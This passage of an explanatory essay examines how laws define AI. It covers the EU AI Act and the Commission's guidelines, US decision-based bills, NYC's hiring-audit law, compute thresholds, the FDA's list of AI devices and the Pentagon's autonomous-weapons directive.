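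One way to reconcile the two statements is to separate the rules from the program that applies them. Suppose a benefits office has three rules. A claimant with savings below £10,000 passes the savings test, a claimant who lives alone passes the household test, and a claimant who passes both tests gets the payment. One programmer writes the rules as steps that always run in the same order. Another stores them as three statements and adds an inference engine, a general program that starts from the question of whether a claimant gets the payment, finds the rule that would answer it, and then looks for the facts and other rules needed to apply it.

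The two programs give every claimant the same answer. The first matches the Commission's description of "basic data processing", which follows explicit instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The second uses a deductive engine and the chaining of rules, both of which the Commission lists as AI techniques. The benefits program introduced at the beginning is of the first kind, so it falls outside the Act. If its supplier rebuilt it as the second kind, it could become a high-risk AI system, even though its decisions would stay the same and claimants could not tell which version had refused them.

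The Act doesn't limit AI to machine learning. Article 10, on data quality, contains a separate rule for high-risk AI systems that don't involve training a model, and legislators kept a version of that rule when they amended the article in 2026. They evidently expected some AI systems not to learn from data.

### Two clear cases and a chess program

The chatbot and the number-plate reader both clearly meet the Act's definition. The Commission's examples of machine learning include language models that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and image classifiers trained on labelled pictures. The second example describes the part of the plate reader that recognises characters. The part that checks a list of stolen cars would be basic data processing on its own, but the Act applies to systems, so the recogniser makes the whole plate reader count as AI. Data Protection Report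 takes a similar view of tools that combine a simple method with a more advanced one.

The Act does not necessarily impose many duties on a system that counts as AI, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under it. The Act's rules on biometric identification cover recognising people by their physical or behavioural features, so they don't apply to reading number plates.

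The chess program is harder to classify. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques, and searching is all the chess program does. A few pages later, however, the Commission gives a chess program that uses minimax as an example of a "classical heuristic" outside the definition. The chess program in the first section also chooses its moves by minimax.

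The Commission explains that such programs apply predefined rules, don't learn from data and may lack adaptability. But adaptability is optional under the third element, and expert systems don't learn from data either, yet the Commission cites early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI. In a later paragraph it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

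The OECD seems to disagree about chess. Its post uses Deep Blue, which also worked by search, to illustrate a system whose engineers supplied the rules. Those rules let it play legal moves, but its good moves came mostly from its ability "to reason about future trajectories in the game". Recital 12 treats reasoning as going beyond basic data processing, and Deep Blue reasoned as much as any expert system.

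Nobody needs to regulate a chess program, but the same method can draw up a hospital's staff rota by searching through possible rotas and scoring each with a formula that a manager wrote. A nurse who always gets the night shifts might want to know whether the Act covers the rota program, and the guidelines support both answers.

### The dispute over logistic regression

The Commission also excludes systems that it thinks infer only "in a narrow manner". Its list begins with systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission writes that these systems can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of use could be one sign of this.

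The sentence could mean that a system built on logistic regression is not AI, or only that software for speeding up calculations such as logistic regression is not AI. The Commission's other examples fit the second reading better. They include a model that makes weather simulations run faster and one that helps a satellite network share out its bandwidth. A credit score estimates whether a person will repay and doesn't speed anything up.

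Banks had hoped for the first reading. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the financial sector, especially banks, had requested. According to Data Protection Report, lenders and insurers rely on these methods to assess consumers, and an exclusion would take many otherwise high-risk systems out of the Act altogether.

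The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected the day after the draft came out. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that logistic regression still falls within the definition whenever someone uses it to make decisions about people. The paper relies on the Commission's explanation in the draft that the excluded systems adjust themselves to compute faster and do not adjust "their decision making models". Fitting a regression to decide who gets a loan or a benefit does adjust such a model.

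ICCL's second objection is that the Commission contradicts Recital 12 when it accepts that a model can infer but still treats it as basic data processing. Under the recital, an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL argues that any one of the three is enough.

ICCL's third objection is that the Commission's reasons are strange. ICCL writes that how long people have used a method should be irrelevant, and so should a system's performance, which the Commission uses to exclude another group.

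ICCL's first point depends on reading one loosely written paragraph in light of another, and a bank's lawyer could reply that a finished credit score makes no adjustments. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. The Commission defines basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage of a system's life, but a lender's program learns its weights from past loans. The Commission also describes supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and applies what it has learned to new cases, and gives a spam filter as an example of AI. Developers have often built spam filters with logistic regression, and a lender follows the same steps when it labels old loans "repaid" or "defaulted" and fits a formula to them.

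The second objection is also sound. Neither Article 3(1) nor the passages on inference in Recital 12 contain the idea of inferring "in a narrow manner", and the Commission's power to explain the law doesn't allow it to add an exception.

One rationale for the exclusion for long use is that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand, as Data Protection Report suggests. Lenders have decades of experience with regression, and anyone with the weights can check a score by hand, which nobody can do with a large neural network. Some applicants would benefit if the exemption encouraged lenders to keep to methods that the applicants' advisers could follow.

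Age is a poor test of whether something is AI. The Commission counts expert systems as AI, and they are decades old. A test based on age would also make the legal definition shift over time, since neural networks would eventually stop being AI merely because people had grown used to them. Knowing a method well does little to help an inspector judge a particular score. A lender that fits a new formula next year will use new records, which may contain new mistakes, such as a missed payment that resulted from a bill sent to an old address. As it stood in 2025, the Act already had an exemption for old products, which covered most high-risk systems in use before August 2026 until someone substantially modified them.

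The OECD's answer to the argument from simplicity is more convincing. A simple system can still carry risks, but it may be easier to prove safe. A lender whose score uses a dozen inputs could probably document and test it fairly cheaply, so simplicity is a better argument for lighter duties than for none.

The Act's drafters relied on risk categories to separate trivial uses of AI from serious ones, so a wide definition adds no duties for most suppliers. Consumer credit is in the high-risk category, however. The exclusion therefore matters to lenders, who can avoid the high-risk duties only by showing that their tool isn't an AI system.

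### "Due to its performance"

The last of the Commission's exclusions covers simple prediction systems. A system falls outside the definition "due to its performance" if that performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. The examples are all harmless. One program predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be last week's average, and another always forecasts the average share price, to give developers a baseline for comparing better models.

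The Commission presumably meant simple systems, but it described systems that perform no better than simple ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would default on a loan. A rule that predicts that everyone will repay is right 950 times. A neural network that refuses 40 applicants, 20 of whom would have defaulted, wrongly refuses 20 and misses 30 defaulters, so it is also right 950 times.

If performance is measured by accuracy, the network does no better than the basic rule, so it isn't an AI system under the Commission's wording. But the network has turned away 20 people who would have paid, while the basic rule refuses nobody. Read literally, the exclusion benefits a supplier who builds a complicated system that works badly. A measure that counts the money lost on defaults, for example, might avoid this result, but the Commission doesn't name a measure.

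It is also uncertain whether logistic regression is a "basic statistical learning rule". All the examples are averages, which suggests that it isn't. Data Protection Report criticizes the Commission for not drawing a clear line between basic and advanced methods.

The table gives the most likely result for each of the five systems, together with the best argument against it.

| System | AI system under Article 3(1)? | Best argument for the opposite answer |
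|---|---|---|
| Benefits program | No, since it follows fixed rules that officials wrote | A version with an inference engine would use a listed AI technique |
| Credit score | Probably, since it learns from labelled data | The Commission names logistic regression in its exclusions |
| Chess program | No, according to the guidelines | The Commission lists search methods as AI techniques |
| Number-plate reader | Yes | None of any weight |
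| Chatbot | Yes | None of any weight |

The American definition of 2018 plausibly covers all five. The Act's treatment of the number-plate reader matches the view of most of the AI researchers in the 2019 survey and conflicts with that of the officials in Seattle.

A company can partly avoid the question of whether its tool counts as AI. Data Protection Report advises setting aside software that obviously isn't AI, such as word processors, and then asking whether the Act prohibits the use, calls it high-risk or attaches transparency duties to it. If the use is prohibited, arguing that the tool isn't AI may be pointless, because the practice probably breaks other laws too. If the use is high-risk or carries transparency duties, the blog suggests checking whether an exclusion applies.

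### What legislators changed in 2026

The Commission adopted the final guidelines in July 2025 with the passages that ICCL had criticised still in place. Legislators had a chance to deal with the problem themselves on 8 July 2026, when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, passed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives their reasons, which include late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

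The amendments entered into force on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the official text, they postponed the duties for high-risk systems, simplified paperwork for smaller firms and prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They also changed the Act's list of definitions, but a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the first, Article 3(1).

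The EU rewrote the definition of a "safety component", a part of a product that can make an AI system high-risk. According to the EU's explanation, the old wording did not provide "the necessary clarity" for suppliers and risked extending the high-risk category too far. The new wording depends on what the supplier intends the component to do. The EU kept its definition of "AI system", although people had made much the same complaint about it. That definition may have been harder to change because the scope of the whole Act depends on it, and because new wording would have departed from the OECD text that other governments use.

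The new prohibitions apply to an AI system that makes a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person. They don't cover someone who makes the same picture by hand with an ordinary photo editor, because the definition of an AI system includes an element of autonomy and here a person controls every step. That element excludes hardly anything else. The victim may still be able to rely on criminal law, which the amendments leave in place.

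The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission cites no judgment on Article 3(1), which had applied for less than six months when it adopted the final guidelines. Until the Court rules, other authorities have to interpret the definition themselves, and the amendments divide this work between them. The Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of chatbots whose supplier also developed the underlying model, with a few exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, including a bank's credit-scoring system. The Commission will therefore apply its guidelines mainly to products that are obviously AI, while the authorities of 27 countries will handle most of the doubtful cases and may disagree.

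The Court is unlikely to hear a case about credit scoring soon. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028, so a lender can't yet have broken the credit scoring rules. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, so a company accused of breaching one could be the first to argue before the Court that its software doesn't infer.

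## Law that defines AI by the decision, by model size, or not at all

A supplier could bring the benefits program under the EU's AI Act or keep it out by storing the same rules differently, even though every claimant would get the same answer. Legislators can avoid this by basing the law on something other than how the software works. Some use whether the software affects an important decision about a person, and others use the amount of computation that went into training a model. A few leave AI out of the law and regulate the harm instead.

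The Aspen Digital handbook that Garcia and Tursman edited sorts legal definitions into four families, each descended from one text.

| Family | Original text | What brings software into it | Later examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | US defence authorisation act, 2018 | It fits one of five descriptions of what AI does | Many federal bills, which adopt the wording by reference |
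| AI system | OECD principles, 2019 | It produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations for an objective | EU AI Act, Colorado's AI Act |
| Automated decision system | Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019 | It makes a decision about people or helps someone make one | California's privacy rules |
| General-purpose AI | EU AI Act | It can do many different tasks, which regulators often judge by the size of the model | California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act |

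Drafters mix the families freely. The EU's AI Act, for example, combines the OECD's definition with a measure of size for the largest models.

Garcia and Tursman point out that the OECD had to revise its definition after ChatGPT appeared, while the decision-based definition needed no update. A lender that replaced its credit score with a chatbot would still be deciding who gets a loan.

### Any software behind an important decision

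The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make large American companies assess how their decision software affects people. As Winters, Cavello and Richardson explain in *Lineage Entries*, the handbook's chapter on this family, the 2019 version covered any computational process that makes a decision affecting consumers or "facilitates human decision making". B Cavello, a former adviser to the bill's sponsor, Senator Ron Wyden, says the 2022 version covers any software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". This wording no longer makes software sound like a person who decides, and requires only a result that someone uses.

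Both versions mention machine learning, statistics and AI only as examples, so nobody has to establish whether a program is AI. The definition requires only that a program's result be a basis for a decision, so it covers both the credit score, used in granting loans, and the benefits program, used in paying claims.

A spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's income also meets the definition, and critics cite this example to show that such definitions are absurdly broad. Cavello accepts the example but replies that a spreadsheet is a consequential technology when people use it to make consequential decisions.

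The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* excludes "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, from its definition. The bill's duties apply only to "critical decisions" in areas such as education, employment, healthcare, housing and financial services. They fall on companies with average annual receipts above $50 million, an equity value above $250 million or data on more than a million consumers, and on smaller firms that supply them. The company must also come under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

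These conditions produce some odd results for the five systems.

| System | Automated decision system? | Would anyone have duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits program | Yes | Almost certainly not, because the FTC supervises companies and the list of critical decisions omits public benefits |
| Credit score | Yes | A large mortgage company would, but a bank would not, because the FTC has no authority over banks |
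| Chess program | Arguably, if a player uses it to choose a move | No, because a chess move is not a critical decision |
| Number-plate reader | Yes, because officers stop cars on its alerts | No, because the police are not a company |
| Chatbot | Yes, if a landlord uses it to rank tenants, for example | Yes, if the landlord is large enough |

The definition therefore clearly covers the benefits program and the credit score, but the conditions on who must comply exempt the benefits office and the banks. Congress could fix this without changing the definition by giving the duties to other agencies as well.

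The word "decision" may cause more trouble. The bill doesn't define it, and Cavello expects that lawyers could exploit this when software acts on someone's behalf. If an AI agent cancels a tenancy, the landlord might argue that nobody made a decision.

Congress has not passed any version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. LegiScan's page on the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* lists the latest Senate bill as waiting in committee. According to PolicySoup's summary of the 2025 act, the House version covers machine learning and similar systems, so whether the law applies would again depend on how the software works.

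### New York's task force

New York City tried a decision-based approach before Congress did. In 2017 the city council created a task force to examine the automated decision systems that city agencies used, and Mayor Bill de Blasio convened it in 2018 with 18 months to report. Brooklyn Eagle (2019) found that after a year its members were still unsure how to define the systems they were supposed to examine.

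O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, recounts a hearing at which a New York City agency objected that the city task force's definition of automated decision systems might include spreadsheet formulas. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that one member wanted a broad definition that included them. By the end, O'Shaughnessy writes, the task force had given up on deciding how the city should use such systems and was trying only to define which ones needed oversight. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) described even its final recommendations as advisory.

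The AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a shadow report by a coalition of outside groups, also blames secrecy. The "black boxes" in its title refer to both the software and the way the government worked.

The agency's objection was reasonable, because a review of every formula in every city office would never end. The federal bill can still use a wide definition because separate clauses specify which decisions matter and who must comply, while the task force tried to settle all of this in one definition.

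The city now asks its agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year, but whoever fills in the report still decides which tools count. A state audit published in 2026 criticised the city for relying on agencies to report themselves, according to City & State (2026).

### A hiring law that employers can step outside

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits private employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

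The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

Suppose two firms buy the same program for scoring job candidates. The first gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, the interview 35 per cent and references 25 per cent. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other criterion, so the firm has to pay for an audit. The second gives the score 40 per cent, the interview 40 per cent and references 20 per cent. It doesn't need an audit because the score no longer counts for more than the interview, although the score has the same weight at both firms.

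*Null Compliance* reports how this worked in practice. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. They checked a random sample of 391 employers. The sample was drawn mostly from firms that had hired the university's graduates, so the study provides little evidence about jobs in shops or warehouses.

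| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

*Null Compliance* (2024) shows why nobody can say whether the 95 per cent of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. The title refers to this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

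The researchers then wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer in the study had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The published results look suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a program passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators conventionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

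Employers have a good reason to do that. The law sets no minimum ratio, but anyone who sues under other discrimination laws can use a bad one as evidence. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more, so an employer's lawyer may well advise that not complying is safer.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 public audits from the law's first sixteen months. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from that count, because the number of audits the law required is unknown.

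### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

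Timko and Schmidt also explain that the DCWP chose the 32 companies from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits. Reviewing those companies can show whether employers that accept that the law applies to them follow it properly, but it can't identify employers that wrongly decided the law didn't apply.

The DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to look for violations that nobody has complained about. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the way the law works seems unlikely to produce such evidence.

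*Null Compliance* blames the law, arguing that it gives the DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the DCWP has this power but rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, better enforcement could fix part of the problem, though inspectors would still have to find out how much weight each employer gives a score.

### How much a person has to do

Ben Winters, who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2019 federal bill, saw the same weakness in that bill, because a company could avoid it by describing its process as less automated than it was. The 2022 wording is harder to avoid, because a score is "a basis" for a decision even if it counts for a tenth of the total. But it also covers spreadsheets, and legislators probably have to choose between a definition that sounds absurd and one that employers can avoid.

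California's privacy regulator bases its rule on the human's role in a decision rather than on the software. The rule, finalized in September 2025, covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Spreadsheets and calculators are exempt as long as they don't replace human decisions. According to Rashida Richardson's handbook entry on the rule, industry groups still called it too broad and vague.

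California's rule assumes that a qualified reviewer will really review each decision. A loan officer with the required training and authority would meet its conditions on paper even with only four minutes per file. Law professor Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns that people tend to follow a computer's advice because they lack time or because it lets them avoid responsibility. He therefore thinks many of the risks are similar whether or not a person signs off the decision.

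### Counting the arithmetic

A law that defines AI by the decisions it is used for suits software with one job. Garcia and Tursman compare the newer models to general-purpose computers, because a developer can't foresee everything people will do with them. Legislators who want such models tested before release have to require the developer to do it, and they need a way to identify which models to cover. Nobody can reliably measure a model's abilities before it exists, so legislators have used the amount of training computation as a substitute.

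The unit is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A rule of thumb for estimating the operations used to train a large language model is to multiply the number of adjustable weights by the number of pieces of text in the training data, then by six. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion pieces of text, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The table shows the main thresholds as the EU and California adopted them.

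| Rule | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | More than 10^23 operations, for a model that can generate language, images or video | The Commission presumes that the model is general-purpose, and its developer has to document it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10^25 operations | The law presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
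| California's SB 53, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | The model is a "frontier model", and its developer must publish information about it and report critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, for large developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | The developer must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks |

GPT-3 would pass only the first of these thresholds. The Commission also looks at what a model does, so a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if the computation used to train it passed the threshold. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model is responsible as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

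The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to check. If a company ran 10,000 chips for 30 days and each did 10^15 useful operations a second, the total is about 2.6 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below California's. An inspector with the chip records and electricity bills would reach about the same figure as the company. Some details still need rules, such as whether to count the computation another model used to write training text. But a developer can't change whether the law covers a model by describing the model differently, as an employer in New York can with a score.

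A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As computation gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross it, and as methods improve, dangerous abilities need less computation. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now will take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, below both the Californian threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training computation also doesn't account for gains made after training, such as those from letting a model work longer on each answer.

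Legislators knew this, so the EU lets the Commission change its threshold without a new act of parliament and designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. California requires its technology department to review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because focusing on the largest models might give people a false sense of security about smaller, specialised ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations. The change makes some sense because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and a badly drawn threshold does less harm when the duties are light.

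The revenue threshold also has a weakness, because a new company with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train an enormous model and have only the lighter duties. Garcia and Tursman mention a different measure of size, the 45 million monthly users that bring an online platform under the strictest part of the EU's Digital Services Act. Counting users measures how many people a product can affect, but only after its release, which is too late for a law that requires tests before release.

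None of these laws helps someone treated badly by a small program. Fitting a credit-scoring model with a dozen inputs to 100,000 past loans takes perhaps a billion operations, so the EU's lowest threshold is about a hundred trillion times too high to cover it.

### Leaving AI out of the law

Garcia ends the handbook by suggesting that drafters sometimes shouldn't define AI at all. Discrimination, unsafe products, deception and invasions of privacy are older than AI, and a law against them applies whatever the technology. He notes that in laws that do define AI, companion terms such as "high-risk system" and "consequential decision" often determine what is covered more than the definition does. The American bill is an example, since its lists of decisions and companies determine the outcome for nearly every system in the table of five. Garcia thinks such terms may sometimes be enough without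 a definition of AI.

He also warns that drafters tend to write the technology of the day into law. Early internet copyright law assumed that a central company could remove infringing files on request, which suited large platforms but was a poor fit for file-sharing between individuals.

O'Shaughnessy's example from Britain supports the case for neutrality. In 2020, after the pandemic closed exam halls, regulators calculated school grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. They used statistical techniques that were decades old, yet senior civil servants resigned after an outcry over bias and secrecy. A law on fair grading would have covered this method even though a law on complex AI would have missed it. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school whose admissions program, in the 1980s, had learned from past decisions to mark down women and applicants from immigrant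 backgrounds. Ordinary discrimination law can deal with that whether or not the program counts as AI.

He also identifies the most serious gap in this approach, which is that most discrimination law protects listed characteristics, such as skin colour, while a program can sort people into groups that no legislator has thought of. For example, a lender's model might find that people who apply after midnight default slightly more often, and the lender might charge them more. If those applicants don't differ from others in any protected characteristic, discrimination law wouldn't protect them, even if night workers paid extra for years. He recommends rules for particular sectors because he thinks the uses of AI vary too much for one set of rules.

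Laws against harm also depend on someone noticing the harm. A rejected candidate rarely knows that a program scored them, let alone how it scored everyone else, and *Null Compliance* points out that the federal agency that handles employment discrimination usually needs a complaint before it can investigate. Requiring employers to tell candidates would help, but the law would then have to specify what they must disclose, which brings back the problem of definition. Similarly, a court can make a developer pay for damage under general law, but a legislator who wants developers to test models before release has to say which models.

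Garcia accepts that definitions are often unavoidable. Lawmakers can do without one where the victim can see the harm and has someone to sue, as with the exam grades. Where the harm is hidden, the better choice is probably a wide definition with light duties, such as a notice to everyone whom a program has scored, whatever weight the score had. Employers would gain little by arguing that such a light duty didn't apply to them, and researchers, who have had nothing to count, could count the notices.

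## Medicine, defence and business: AI as a claim about a product

Leaving AI out of the law, as Garcia suggests, is roughly what the United States already does with medical devices. A program that looks for bleeding on brain scans needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because its maker intends doctors to use it on patients. It would need the same permission if it ran on hand-written rules. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't mention AI either, and American regulators have punished companies for false claims about AI without having to define it. The AI label still affects which devices appear in the statistics and which companies attract investors.

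### How the FDA compiles its list

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the United States. The update of 4 September 2026 brought it to 1,614 entries, about 76 per cent of them in radiology, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA web page, explains that staff find devices mainly by searching the public summaries of the agency's decisions for AI-related terms from an FDA glossary, or by a device's classification. They do not check each device against a definition of AI. The FDA calls the list "not a comprehensive resource" and notes that the summaries leave out most of what a company may submit. A device whose summary hasn't been published can't be added until a later update.

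The list is therefore largely the result of a keyword search, like the one Liu and colleagues built to count research papers, and it also favours people who use the expected vocabulary. Suppose two companies fit the same logistic regression to hospital records to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but one company's summary mentions "machine learning" and the other's mentions "a statistical model". The list would probably include only the first product, although the two are identical and went through the same kind of review.

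The FDA has also changed how it compiles the list. An archived FDA page, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes an earlier version for which staff also reviewed material published by manufacturers, so a company's own publicity could help put its device on the list. Any growth in medical AI measured from the list therefore partly reflects changes in how companies describe their products and where the FDA looks.

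The marketing of a medical device does not always match its official summary on whether the device uses AI. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *JAMA Network Open*, compared the marketing of 119 devices with their FDA clearance summaries for claims about AI and machine learning, and judged 96 consistent, 8 contentious and 15 discrepant. A mismatch doesn't prove that a company lied, since the summaries are short and a product may have changed after clearance. But a hospital can reach different conclusions about whether it is buying AI depending on whether it reads the brochure or the FDA summary.

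### Why a doctor asks about use before technique

The hospital would learn more by asking what the FDA cleared the device to do. The intended use states the medical task, which patients the device is for and who acts on the result. A program that moves suspicious brain scans to the front of a radiologist's queue does limited harm if it misses one, because the radiologist still reads that scan in its normal turn. If a hospital used the same program to decide which patients could go home, a miss could be fatal.

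How often a program's alerts are correct depends on the patients scanned as well as the task. If a program detects 90 per cent of bleeds and correctly clears 90 per cent of scans without one, its results will differ between an emergency department and a clinic. In an emergency department where 200 of every 1,000 scanned patients have a bleed, it raises 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 69 per cent of its alerts are correct. In a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 have a bleed, it raises 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so 8 per cent are correct. These percentages would be the same whether the program was a neural network or a list of rules.

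The FDA's list gives little indication of how good the evidence for a device is. Of the 1,614 entries, IntuitionLabs counts 1,553 that came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Another 40 were novel devices with no such predecessor, and 21 went through premarket approval, the most demanding route. The 510(k) route often requires no clinical trial. The FDA does review safety and effectiveness, but clearance does not prove that patients do better when their doctors use the device.

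The FDA also categorizes devices by what they do. Of the 211 devices it added in July 2025, 58 shared one product code, for software that processes radiology images automatically, as Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The code does not specify which methods those programs use, which a computer scientist would want to know.

Technique still matters for testing. A conventional image classifier can give only the answers its developers provided for, while a large language model can answer questions outside its intended use and make up findings that are not on the scan. Testing a language model for one task therefore leaves much of its behaviour untested. The FDA plans to look for ways to tag devices that contain such models, so that doctors and patients can recognise them.

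Medicine's working definition of AI is closest to the sociotechnical system of STS, because it includes patients and staff as well as software. The two fields disagree about how much to include. The FDA draws the boundary at the manufacturer's stated purpose, whereas an STS scholar would also want to know what the night shift does with the alerts. The computer scientist's standard model fits medicine less well, because a program can achieve its objective of matching expert labels almost perfectly and still be no use to a patient whose condition has no treatment.

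### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and defines them as systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The department dropped the word "human" before "operator", which was in the 2012 version, but as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, it also defined an operator as a person, so the scope stayed the same.

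The definition covers weapons that a person supervises and can stop, so it includes the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies have used since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the gun picks targets by fixed criteria such as speed and course, and does not learn. The 2012 directive from the US Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons didn't select people as targets.

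Read literally, the directive's definition would also cover landmines, which "select" whoever steps on them, so the directive exempts mines by name. Russell and Norvig could dismiss the pocket calculator as an unhelpful example of an agent, but an officer who has to know which weapons need a special review can't rely on judgment about which examples are helpful.

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems treats AI separately from autonomy. The department's announcement of the 2023 version listed a requirement that systems "incorporating AI capabilities" also follow its ethical principles for AI. A weapon can therefore have autonomy or AI without having both.

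Much military AI is used for decision support, logistics and office administration rather than as a weapon. Wood and colleagues, who describe these uses, want military debates to avoid the word "AI" as far as possible. Armed forces have used decision support systems since the 1970s, when the systems relied on elaborate decision trees. A modern example, Palantir's MetaConstellation, combines data from satellites, radar and social media. It uses machine learning to track vehicles and also sends alerts when a rule written by the user is met. Clearview AI offered Ukraine a face-recognition system that the company said drew on two billion images from Russian social media.

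These programs can affect who dies without counting as autonomous weapons. Suppose a program proposes 100 targets a day and an officer approves each one after a 20-second look. The officer has selected the targets, so the weapon that strikes them isn't autonomous. Wood and colleagues cite research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. The police officer at the roadside who gets an alert from the number-plate reader is in a similar position but has longer to think.

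The Pentagon's other category, the semi-autonomous weapon, engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how large or loosely described a group can be. An operator who picks out three trucks on a road has clearly selected them, but one who tells a drone to destroy any tank in a valley has left most of the selecting to the drone. An order to attack "the formation near the bridge" falls somewhere in between, particularly if software has to work out which vehicles belong to the formation.

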